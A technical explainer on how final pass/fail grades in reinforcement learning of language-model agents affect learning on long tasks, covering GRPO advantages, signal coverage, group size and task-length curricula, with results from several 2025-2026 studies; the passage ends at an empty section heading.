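# How per-episode success grading penalizes long-horizon tasks in agent training

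## Episodes, pass/fail grades and three ways a task can be long

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by letting it act and rewarding what works. In the basic setup, an agent takes actions in an environment and receives observations from it, and the goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Developers now use these methods to train language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. In a common version for software work, the agent attempts a task, automatic tests grade the finished attempt as a pass or a fail, and the training algorithm makes the actions in passing attempts more likely. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes one example, the coding agent DeepSWE, whose only reward in training was for verified completion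 of the task.

A task can be long because it takes many commands, because it spans several attempts, or because its results become visible only after grading. Whether grading at the end of each attempt penalizes a long task depends on which kind of length it has and on how the training algorithm uses the grade.

### One repair task, from issue to grade

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues trained a software-repair agent in roughly this way and printed one of its tasks in full in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The task comes from DeepChem, an open-source Python library. A user had found that the function that returns a dataset's shape still gave the old shape after they replaced part of the dataset with a smaller part. The user's script builds a dataset of ten rows and removes one, but the function still returns ten rows instead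 of nine.

The agent starts in an isolated environment with the text of that bug report and a copy of the code from before the fix. On each turn it writes some reasoning and exactly one command, then receives the command's output. It can search the files, open one, replace a range of lines or run ordinary shell commands. In a sensible attempt at the DeepChem bug, the agent would run the user's script to see the wrong answer, look for the code behind it, edit that code, run the script again and then issue `submit`, which ends the attempt.

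The grading program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. For this task, a single test decides the grade. It builds a ten-row dataset, removes a row and checks that its shape is nine. The developers' fix adds one line to one file, but the agent does not have to reproduce it. Any edit that passes the test earns 1, and anything else earns 0.

The format follows SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 real software issues. Every SWE-bench task has at least one test that fails before the reference fix and passes after it, and the median task has 51 more tests to check that older functions still work. The DeepChem task lists no such additional tests, so an agent could break something elsewhere in the library and still get a 1.

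An episode is one attempt like this, from its starting state to the point where it ends and is graded. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also count a time-out as an ending in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of agents for long tasks. Golubev and colleagues allowed at most 40 turns per episode in their first stage of training and 80 in their second. A run (also called a trajectory or rollout) is the record of everything the agent saw and did in an episode. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given what the agent has seen so far. Here the policy is the language model, and training changes its numerical parameters. A reward is a number attached to a step. With a pass/fail grade, every step before the last has a reward of zero.

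### From the grade to the update

The return from a given step is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode, usually with an option to count later rewards for less. In the notation of *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If only the last step pays, the sum has one non-zero term at most. Take a passing run of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99: the last action has a return of 1 and the first a return of about 0.37. Discounting therefore already makes a pass worth less at the start of a long run than at the start of a short one. Golubev and colleagues define their objective without it ($\gamma = 1$), so under a plain 1/0 grade each step of a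 passing run has a return of 1 and each step of a failing run has a return of 0.

Policy-gradient methods turn returns into changes of the policy. The idea, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains it, is to adjust the parameters so that actions with better estimated long-term consequences become more probable. Without discounting, the formula is

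$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J$ for its expected return, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability the policy gives action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes that action more probable, and $G_t$ sets how strongly to move them. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over runs of the current policy, which trainers estimate from a batch of runs. The result is only a local direction of improvement, so following it does not guarantee the best possible policy.

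With grades of 1 and 0, the unmodified formula makes the actions in every passing run more probable, however easy the task was. Failing runs contribute nothing to the update because their returns are zero. Trainers usually subtract an estimate of the policy's expected return on the task from the actual return. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better than expected a run or step did. A positive advantage makes the actions more probable, and a negative one makes them less so.

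One way to get the estimate is to train a second model, a critic, to predict the reward still to come. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without a critic. The trainer lets the policy attempt the same task $n$ times and compares each run's reward $r_i$ with the group's own average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

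Suppose the agent attempts the DeepChem bug eight times and passes twice. The mean reward is 0.25. The variance is $(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8 = 0.1875$, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each passing run gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failing run gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one run had passed, its advantage would have been about 2.65 and each failure's about −0.38, so a rare pass pulls harder than a common one. If all eight had failed, or all eight had passed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the group would have taught the agent nothing. (Golubev and colleagues, who used ten runs per task, add a small constant to the denominator, which avoids a division by zero in that case.)

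GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in the run. If a passing run included fifteen commands spent reading irrelevant files, those commands get +1.73 along with the rest. A failing run that found the right file on its second command and then botched the edit gets −0.58 for the good search as well. Over many groups some of these errors should average out, since useful searches turn up more often in runs that pass. But credit assignment, which means working out which actions deserve credit or blame, gets harder in longer runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, notes that spreading one final number over more decisions still does not show which choice mattered, and that the effects of an early choice may appear only many turns later. It also notes that no universal multiplier links length to the noise in the update.

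### Three kinds of long task

The most familiar kind of long task has many steps inside one episode. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to complete it, so it depends on the task and not on the agent attempting it. This differs from the hours a skilled person would need and from the amount of text a model can take in at once. One example is the AppWorld benchmark, where agents operate simulated everyday applications by writing and running Python code. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on AppWorld with a limit of 50 turns, and in *Explore More, Drift Less* they describe its tasks as taking dozens of turns before the tests run.

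Other work is long because it spans several episodes or sessions. Suppose a team wants an agent to modernize the whole DeepChem library, one module per attempt, with each attempt starting from the files the previous one left. Each attempt can be short, but a careless choice in the first can make the fourth much harder, and by then the first has already been graded. Chen and colleagues distinguish episodes from sessions, which are continuous periods of interaction between a user and an agent. A session can contain many episodes, and an episode can span several sessions if the system keeps its state in between. For training, the placement of the grades matters more than the breaks in the work, because a week of work is one long episode if it is graded once at the end and several short ones if it is graded every evening.

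A task can also be long because its result appears after the episode has been graded. The DeepChem repair is about as short as repairs get, but whether it was a good one may still depend on what happens when other people build on the code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, notes that a program can meet its requirements and still expose security flaws or be hard to understand. These problems are present when the tests run, but the harm, such as a break-in or a week of the next developer's time lost, comes later. So the number of commands, whether ten or a thousand, doesn't determine whether a task is long in this sense.

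### Three ways grading can penalize length

Golubev and colleagues explicitly penalized length. In their first training stage, a run lost reward in proportion to its turns beyond the tenth, up to a full point at the limit of 40, so a passing run of 25 turns scored 0.5. Such a penalty is deliberate and visible in the reward formula. A plain grade of 1 or 0 has no such term, but it can still put long tasks at a disadvantage.

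One way is that the grade yields little signal. More steps mean more chances to go wrong, so fewer runs pass, and when all eight runs in a group fail, each gets an advantage of zero. Pu and colleagues define signal coverage as the probability that a group contains both a pass and a fail. When coverage is low, most of the computing time spent on the task contributes nothing to training, and the updates come mainly from easier tasks. Even a mixed group gives less guidance per turn on a long task. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) observes that a single outcome has to supervise more turns.

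Long runs can also drop out of training or count for less in it. An agent has a limited context, the amount of text it can work with at once. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes how search agents can exhaust their context before they produce an answer, so the run ends without any final feedback. Some developers remove over-long runs from the training data to make the reward less noisy. Some training code keeps them but averages the update within each run before averaging across runs, so each token of a 50,000-token run counts a fifth as much as each token of a 10,000-token run. These practices don't always simply push agents toward shorter runs. In Golubev and colleagues' setting, over-long runs often came from an agent stuck in a loop, and discarding them removed examples that would have discouraged looping.

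The remaining penalty is that later consequences earn nothing. The sum in the return stops at the last step of the episode, so nothing that happens after `submit` enters it. Suppose the agent spends six extra turns documenting its DeepChem fix for the next developer. The test result is the same either way, and under the charge described above those six turns, if they came after the tenth, would cost 0.2 of reward. With no such charge they would earn zero, and they would still use up part of the turn limit. (The stretch of time whose consequences do affect the update, which Joe Carlsmith has named the incentivized episode, need not match the episode that the engineers had in mind.)

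Weak signal and lost or down-weighted runs affect how fast an agent learns and what data it learns from. A developer can address these problems by collecting more runs per task, raising the limits or changing the averaging, while still training the agent to pass the tests. The missing reward for later consequences is a problem with what the training rewards. Even with unlimited runs and perfect credit for every action, an agent would gain nothing by leaving maintainable code unless a test measured it.

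Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* that length itself is a training bottleneck. Their evidence comes from tasks that share the same decision rules and differ only in how many actions they need. Pu and colleagues blame common practice, mainly making too few attempts at each hard task and degrading the policy by updating it repeatedly on a small pool of tasks.

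## Estimating how much a pass/fail grade teaches at each task length

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability $q$, and a single wrong step makes the attempt fail. If its mistakes are independent of one another, it passes a task of $H$ steps with probability

$$p = q^H .$$

With $q = 0.98$, the agent passes about 82% of its attempts at a 10-step task but only about 5% at a 150-step task. Pu and colleagues calculate signal coverage, the chance that a group is mixed (holds both a pass and a fail), by assuming that the $n$ runs are independent too:

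$$P_{\text{sig}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n .$$

Here $p^n$ is the probability that every run passes, and $(1-p)^n$ is the probability that every run fails (an all-fail group). For the 98% agent this gives:

| Steps ($H$) | Pass probability ($p$) | Coverage, $n = 8$ | Coverage, $n = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
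| 300 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Coverage is highest where half of the runs pass, which for this agent means a task of about 34 steps. The agent learns little from much shorter tasks. On a one-step task, 85% of groups of eight contain only passes, which is mostly harmless because the agent can already do the task. An all-fail group is worse because it contains no successful run to reinforce. At 300 steps, only about one group of eight in 54 contains both passes and failures, so the trainer needs about 430 runs to get one update from the task.

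Going from 8 runs to 32 raises coverage a lot at 150 steps but only a little at 300. When $p$ is tiny, coverage is roughly $n$ times $p$, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows, so quadrupling the runs roughly quadruples coverage but still leaves it very small. Improving the agent helps more. If $q$ rises from 0.98 to 0.99, coverage of the 150-step task with eight runs goes from 0.33 to about 0.87. Long tasks that contribute nothing early in training can therefore become useful later, provided the agent has something else to learn from in the meantime, which is one reason to start with shorter tasks. In one experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), every run failed in about 90% of groups at the start, and that share dropped as the policy improved.

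Length also makes each update noisier. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) prove that if a task has $H$ sub-problems, each solved independently with probability $q$, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimated from pass/fail grades shrinks in proportion to $q^{H/2}$. Averaging over more runs improves the ratio only with the square root of their number, so keeping the estimate equally accurate as tasks get longer takes runs in proportion to $1/p$, where $p = q^H$ is the chance of passing the whole task. In one of their simulated tasks, the first success took more than 12 million samples.

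### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula $q^H$ can overestimate or underestimate an agent's chance of success. The agent may notice a mistake and repair it, so one wrong step doesn't always make the attempt fail. Its per-step accuracy may also change during the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes both points about language models.

The formula greatly overestimated success in the only set of measurements that allows a direct comparison. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school maths problems together so that each answer fed into the next problem. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, as the formula assumes, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two, but it solved 35.1%. It solved 20.1% of chains of three, where the formula gives 56.8%, and 3.6% of chains of five, where the formula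 gives 39%.

That difference has a large effect on training. At a pass rate of 39%, nearly every group of eight would be mixed, while at 3.6%, at most one group in four would be. Motwani and colleagues think long chains need skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values. They model this by multiplying the success rate at each step by an extra reliability factor, which can fall as the chain grows. Whatever the explanation, a developer should measure $p$ on tasks of the intended length rather than extrapolate it from success on single steps.

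### Why a lone pass dominates its group

Coverage counts a group with one pass the same as a group with four, but the updates are quite different. If $k$ of $n$ runs pass, the mean reward is $k/n$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n$. Substituting these into the GRPO formula gives each passing run and each failing run the advantages

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}} .$$

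With $k = 1$, the lone pass gets $\sqrt{n-1}$ and each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or about +5.57 and −0.18 in a group of 32. The lone pass then weighs 31 times as much as any one failure, and as much as all the failures together. The trainer reinforces every step of the passing run equally, including lucky guesses and wasted turns. It pushes all the failures down by the same small amount. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, point out that such an update can't distinguish a near miss from a run that made no progress.

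On long tasks, small groups with mixed results usually contain only one pass. For the 150-step task above, about 84% of mixed groups of eight contain exactly one pass, compared with about 42% of mixed groups of 32. Larger groups produce mixed results more often, and those results depend less on a single run.

### Choosing the number of runs from a pilot

For small $p$, the chance that all runs pass is negligible, and coverage is close to $1-(1-p)^n$. Pu and colleagues solve this for $n$:

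$$n \gtrsim \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-\hat p)} .$$

Here $\tau$ is the coverage the developer wants, and $\hat p$ is the untrained agent's success rate in a pilot on the hardest tasks the developer intends to keep. For 80% coverage, the developer needs about 32 runs per task if the success rate is 5%, and about 160 if it is 1%. The 300-step task in the table would need about 690 runs, or about 200,000 agent steps for that one task in one update.

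Pu and colleagues describe the rule as a first-order floor. A pilot can also mislead, partly because a small one gives little information about rare successes. Twenty attempts without a pass are compatible with a true success rate of zero or of 14%, which call for very different decisions.

An average pass rate can also hide a split between tasks the agent nearly always passes and tasks it nearly never passes. Hu and colleagues ran the model Gemini 3.6 Flash on SWE-Smith, a large collection of software tasks, and it passed 47% of the time on a single attempt. If every task had that success rate, eight attempts would produce at least one pass on more than 99% of tasks, but the measured figure was 52%. About half of the groups of eight attempts would therefore have contained only failures, even though the average pass rate looks ideal for training.

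Coverage is a concave function of $p$, so calculating it from an average success rate can only overstate it. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu et al., 2026) gives an extreme example. In a pilot with one attempt per task, a software-repair agent passed 10.7% of 3,200 training tasks, which would suggest that about 60% of groups of eight attempts are mixed. But in a fresh set of attempts, the agent passed 99.4% of the tasks it had solved in the pilot and 0.5% or less of the others. When calculated separately for each difficulty level, coverage is below 3%.

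It therefore makes sense to estimate the success rate of each task separately and update the estimates as the agent changes. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) proposes spending part of the budget on a few trial runs of each task during training, then giving the remaining runs to tasks with mixed results. This saves computing time on tasks that are already easy, but it risks skipping a hard task that the agent occasionally passes if it happens to fail every trial run.

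### The CANOPY experiments

Many developers have taken the problems above as evidence that training on a final pass/fail grade alone soon stops improving agents on long tasks. Pu and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this limit comes from the common practices they criticize, not from the grading itself. Their recipe, CANOPY, combines larger groups with several measures to keep the policy from degrading under repeated updates.

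Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, was trained on the 90 training tasks of AppWorld. Each update used 32 runs of every task, or 2,880 runs, and a run earned a reward of 1 only if it passed all of the task's tests. After 90 updates, the agent completed 86.9% of the 168 standard test tasks and 67.6% of the 417 challenge tasks, which include applications absent from training. It ranked first on the benchmark's public leaderboard in February 2026.

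Those scores also reflect a larger budget at test time. In training, the agent had 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens per run, and for the leaderboard it had 100 turns and about 61,000 tokens. Averaged over four test runs, the larger budget raised the trained agent's score from 79.5% to 83.2% on the standard tasks and from 54.6% to 66.1% on the challenge tasks. The untrained model scored only 32.4% on the standard tasks even with the larger budget, so most of the improvement came from training.

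The training logs fit the coverage formula. All-fail groups disappeared within about ten updates. Later, most groups contained only passes, and the hardest of the three difficulty tiers kept producing mixed groups the longest.

Pu and colleagues then retrained the agent six times, changing one setting each time. The scores are for the standard test tasks at the training budget:

| Change to the recipe | Score (%) | Difference (points) |
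|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | |
| Credit for the share of tests passed | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Average the update within each run first | 74.1 | −5.4 |
| Drop the hardest tier of tasks | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| Remove the KL anchor | 72.5 | −7.0 |
| 8 runs per task instead of 32 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| Split each batch into two updates | 62.1 | −17.4 |

The KL anchor is a small penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. Without it, the agent's choices became much less varied after about 70 updates and its score on the development tasks stopped improving. Splitting a batch means the trainer updates the policy on half the runs and then on the other half, which by then come from a slightly outdated policy.

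### How far the ablations support the claim

The comparison between groups of 8 and 32 runs is central to the argument, but because the number of updates was fixed, the agent also had only a quarter as many training runs with the smaller groups. Pu and colleagues acknowledge this and call a comparison at equal compute the most important open check on their claim.

Their logs also suggest that a lack of signal isn't the whole explanation. By the last update, the agent trained with groups of eight averaged a reward of 0.93 on the training tasks. The hardest tier makes up 18 of the 90 tasks, so even if every remaining failure fell in that tier, the agent was passing those tasks about two-thirds of the time. The hardest tasks were no longer short of passes, yet the agent did 16 points worse on the test tasks. Less varied experience or slower learning earlier in training might explain that.

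The split-batch result is also hard to interpret because splitting the batch both doubled the number of updates and halved the number of runs used for each. Pu and colleagues therefore don't attribute the loss to outdated runs alone.

They trained only one agent per variant, so their error estimate of roughly half a point covers testing but not differences between training runs. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, repeated their AppWorld training three times and report 66.4 ± 4.8 on the same test tasks. If CANOPY varies by a similar amount, the differences of five to seven points could be partly due to chance, but the two differences above 16 points are much harder to explain that way.

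Other features of the experiment limit how far the results generalize. The agent saw the same 90 tasks at every update, which is when a policy is most likely to narrow, so the KL anchor may matter less with a larger pool of tasks. The results also depended on a reliable simulated environment. With comparable training recipes, scores stalled near 47% before Pu and colleagues fixed faults in the server that ran the environment, and reached 73–74% afterward. If a server crash counts as a failed attempt, it distorts the grades used for training.

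Pu and colleagues' software-repair experiment used a larger pool of 5,639 tasks from 1,667 code repositories. They trained the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B, with 16 runs per task because each run took more compute. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked repair tasks, rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with a larger budget at test time. They published no ablations for this experiment, so the result supports the whole recipe rather than any particular group size. Runs that produced no usable patch received −0.2 and wrong patches received 0, so the grade wasn't strictly pass/fail, and a group without a single pass could still produce an update.

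The starting score also depends heavily on how the agent is set up. Hou and colleagues got 53.2% from the same model before any training when they let it reason before acting and gave it up to 150 turns and different software tools. A more generous setup might therefore have provided some of CANOPY's 16.6-point gain without any training.

### Group size at equal compute

The best evidence on the check that Pu and colleagues left open comes from single-turn maths problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, held the total number of runs fixed and varied the group size, which is the number of runs per problem in each update. The best group size grew with the total budget and then levelled off. Models trained with small groups improved quickly and then plateaued, while those trained with larger groups kept improving for longer. This supports the view that eight runs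 are too few when compute is plentiful.

On hard problems, which the untrained model solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best group size levelled off earlier than on easy ones. Very large groups used much of the budget on problems that never produced a pass, while smaller groups allowed more updates on problems that sometimes did. However, larger groups solved more of the hard problems at least once in four attempts, so the right size depends on whether the developer wants a higher average score or an agent that can solve problems it could not solve before. The best size in these experiments was also smaller with fewer training problems, so it may not suit AppWorld's 90 tasks.

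Smaller studies mostly agree that the best number of runs per problem depends on the compute budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that groups of 32 runs made the best use of each distinct problem, but that smaller groups were better when compute was scarce. *R³L* (2026) reports diminishing returns from larger groups and recommends eight runs, but it tested only groups of 4, 8 and 16 on agent and maths tasks, using a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

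A developer can also vary the group size by difficulty. *CoScale-RL* (2026) got better results with 160 runs for each harder problem and 40 for each easier one than with 80 for every problem, at equal compute. However, the test had only ten problems, and most of the gain came from two hard ones that went unsolved with the uniform group size.

Large groups have bigger drawbacks in agent training than these maths results suggest. With a fixed number of runs, attempting each task 32 times instead of eight leaves room for only a quarter as many different tasks. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use a command line, adds that a group can't be scored until its slowest run ends, which leaves hardware idle. In the report's trial of GRPO, the agent solved 51.7% of test tasks after both 10 and 20 updates, and the developers chose to train with a critic instead.

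A critic doesn't need repeated runs of a task or a group with both passes and failures, but it doesn't make up for a lack of passes. In the *T1* project, a critic that predicted rewards better did not by itself lead to higher rewards, and the report notes that no critic can reveal progress that the grade leaves out. On AppWorld, Chen and colleagues' agent scored 50.8% when trained with a critic and 71.3% when trained by comparing runs of the same task.

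### Whether to drop the hardest tasks

That 71.3% came from LOOP, Chen and colleagues' training method. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only the two easier tiers of AppWorld, 72 of the 90 tasks, because including the hardest tier "did not help and even hurt performance", though they give no scores for that comparison. In contrast, CANOPY's score fell six points when Pu and colleagues dropped the same tier.

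Pu and colleagues attribute this to LOOP using only six runs per task. With so few runs, hard tasks usually produced no passes, and occasionally a single pass that had an outsized effect. One of Chen and colleagues' own results suggests that the hard tasks were at least within the model's reach. When they sampled the untrained model for hours at many different settings, it eventually solved 87 of the 90 training tasks, and they suspect that the description of the remaining three was incomplete.

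But the explanation doesn't fit LOOP very well. Its reward was the share of tests passed, so a group without a full pass could still produce an update, and the coverage formula doesn't directly apply. LOOP also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the step that gives a lone pass its advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$. (Adding that step lowered LOOP's score by about nine points, which does suggest that outsized updates are harmful.)

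Other differences might account for the disagreement. LOOP allowed 40 turns per attempt where CANOPY allowed 50, and it stopped collecting attempts once 90% of them had finished and each task had at least four. Both rules would tend to remove long attempts at hard tasks. Settling the question would require training with and without the hardest tier at both group sizes, but Pu and colleagues made that comparison only at a group size of 32. For now, the evidence favours keeping hard tasks that the agent sometimes passes, if the developer can run enough attempts to see those passes.

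### Tasks the agent almost never passes

Larger groups don't work well once $p$ is close to zero. In Hou and colleagues' software-repair data, the untrained agent passed 0.5% of attempts on 1,087 medium tasks and 0.2% on 1,771 hard ones. Together, these tasks made up nearly nine-tenths of the training set. Groups of 32 would contain both passes and failures at most 15% of the time on the medium tasks and 6% on the hard ones. For 80% coverage, the pilot rule requires about 320 runs per medium task and 800 per hard task, and attempts by one of the models in the study averaged more than 80 turns.

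Hou and colleagues trained an agent with plain GRPO in groups of eight, after which it solved 8.1% of the tasks it had initially failed. That is more than the initial coverage would suggest, presumably because some of what the agent learned from the few mixed groups carried over to other tasks. The figure rose to 18.9% when they had a stronger model propose short stretches of work partway through failed runs. They did not try larger groups, so their results don't show how much of this increase more runs alone would have achieved.

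## Choosing how long the training tasks should be

If an agent almost never passes the tasks that matter, a developer can change the tasks instead of adding more attempts. The developer can train only on shorter tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to longer ones, or lengthen the tasks in stages as the agent improves. The alternative is to train at full length and accept that the agent will learn nothing from most runs for a while.

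Shorter tasks produce more passes, but they may leave out what makes long work hard, such as keeping track of a growing set of files or discovering that an edit made an hour earlier was wrong. Experiments on whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones have produced conflicting results.

### When only the number of actions changes

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so comparing them with short tasks rarely isolates the effect of length. Kim and colleagues isolated it by changing only the number of actions in Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. In Sudoku, the number of empty cells sets the length.

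Longer versions of the puzzles made reinforcement learning severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to difficulty with credit assignment and to exploration that rarely finds a complete correct sequence. *The Hidden Wall* (2026), WisPaper's summary of the study, reports that scores on the longer puzzles improve at first and then collapse.

Training recovered when Kim and colleagues reduced the number of decisions. In one method, they used macro actions, which combine several actions into one choice. If the agent fills three cells per turn, a 30-cell puzzle takes ten decisions instead of 30. In the other, they split the puzzle into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block. The macro-action result is better evidence that length was the obstacle, because subgoals also let the trainer reward partial progress.

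Agents trained with fewer decisions also did better on puzzles longer than those in training, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. According to WisPaper, agents trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45, but they struggled when a puzzle needed a solving technique not seen in training. The increase in difficulty may also be smaller than the cell counts suggest. If the agent keeps its macro actions at test time, filling 45 cells three at a time takes 15 decisions, fewer than filling 20 cells one at a time.

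The term "horizon generalization" is older than this study. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to agents whose policies, after training on nearby goals, succeed more often at distant ones, and proves that such policies exist. We can expect them, according to the paper, because a good policy takes the same action toward a distant goal as toward a waypoint on the way there, so an agent that can reach each waypoint can then reach the goal. The proof doesn't guarantee that any particular training run will produce such a policy.

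### A model that failed beyond its training length

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no transfer to tasks four times as long as those in training. The training was supervised, so the model learned to copy correct actions from recorded examples instead of making its own attempts and being graded on them. Each task was a chain of table operations, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At every step the model saw all the tables produced so far and two candidate operations, and had to issue the right one as a tool call.

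The model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned from 800 correct actions in each condition, which amounts to 200 four-step workflows or 50 sixteen-step ones. It then attempted 20 new workflows of each length:

| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| 4-step workflows only | 20/20 | 5/20 | 0/20 |
| Workflows of the tested length | 20/20 | 20/20 | 17/20 |

Accumulated small errors can't explain the zero success rate. Nie and colleagues placed the four-step model at correct intermediate points of the 16-step workflows and asked only for the next action. After step four, it chose the expected action 50.4% of the time, about chance with two candidates. Because its accuracy per step collapsed, the formula $q^H$, which assumes a constant $q$, would have been badly wrong.

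The model could also make mistakes and still finish, because a wrong call left the tables unchanged and the model had 32 calls to complete 16 steps. If each call after step four had independently had a 50% chance of being correct, the model would have finished more than 80% of the workflows. It finished none, so it was probably repeating calls that the environment had already rejected.

Showing the model only the contents of the tables needed for the correct next operation restored its performance without further training, and it completed 18 of the 20 long workflows. This reduced view reveals part of the answer, so Nie and colleagues also tried naming the needed tables while still showing all of them. The model completed 7 of the 20 workflows with this hint alone and 19 with both the hint and the reduced view.

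Longer input by itself seems to have mattered less. In a separate test on eight-step workflows, adding eight irrelevant tables made the prompt more than four times as long, but completions fell only from 8 to 7 out of 20.

### Why the two results may differ

Model size is an unlikely explanation, since Kim and colleagues also worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's *horizon length*, a short note on their study. The training method could matter, because a model that copies correct actions never practises in the situations its own mistakes create, while reinforcement learning trains the agent on states it reaches itself. Nie and colleagues note that their experiments do not test exploration or credit assignment, the two difficulties Kim and colleagues blame for instability.

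Some separate evidence suggests that supervised agents are more sensitive than reinforcement learning agents to the lengths they train on. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), agents trained by imitation got worse at reaching nearby goals as their training goals became more distant, and agents trained by reinforcement learning declined less. This result concerns transfer from long tasks to short ones, so it bears only indirectly on the disagreement.

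A difference between the tasks could also explain both results. Once an agent has filled 20 cells of a 45-cell Sudoku, it has a 25-cell Sudoku left, which is within the range it trained on. A long table workflow instead starts out familiar and adds a table at every step, until the agent sees more tables than any training example contained. This explanation fits the finding that the same trained model succeeded once most of the tables were hidden. Confirming it would require reinforcement learning on the workflows and supervised training on the puzzles.

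Software repair is more like the workflows than the puzzles, because command outputs and edited files accumulate. So a developer of a repair agent has little reason to expect the kind of transfer seen with Sudoku.

Adding long examples doesn't always help either. Nie and colleagues also used supervised training on a 27-billion-parameter model in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of science experiments. After training on short tasks only, the model completed 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks and 5 of 30 at long ones. After training on a mixture of lengths, it picked the reference action more often (82% against 70%) but completed only 27 of 90 attempts over all lengths, compared with 46 after short-only training. Length may not be the cause, because the long tasks were of different kinds from the short ones, and the two conditions also differed in the variety of their training data and in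 how the final model was selected. Still, the result shows that accuracy on the next action can be a poor guide to whether a model will finish the task.

### Lengthening the chain in h1

Motwani and colleagues tested stages directly with reinforcement learning and a pass/fail grade on the final answer. Their 3-billion-parameter model trained first on single school maths problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates per stage. They compared it with models that had the same amount of compute but a different choice of lengths. The numbers below are percentages of test chains solved:

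| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Random mix of one to five | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One to five in stages | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

Training on single problems barely helped with chains, and training only on chains of five made the model worse at them. In the staged version, each stage prepared the model for the next, and success on chains of five had already risen from 3.6% to 9.2% after the stage with chains of four. With groups of eight runs, that would raise the share of groups with at least one success from about 25% to 54%.

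The run that mixed lengths at random is weak evidence against mixing lengths, because something else probably went wrong in it. Success on chains of two fell to about a third of its starting value, even though the mix contained the same lengths as the staged training, including plenty of short chains that the model could already solve. A missing training signal can explain a lack of improvement, but not a decline of that size.

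Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the staged model scored 10.5%, compared with 5.1% for the untrained model and 6.9% after ordinary training on single problems. Motwani and colleagues also tried training sets with more short chains than long ones, since long examples are expensive to collect. With a mild skew toward short chains, the model did about as well as with equal numbers but needed more training compute.

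### The argument for an exponential saving

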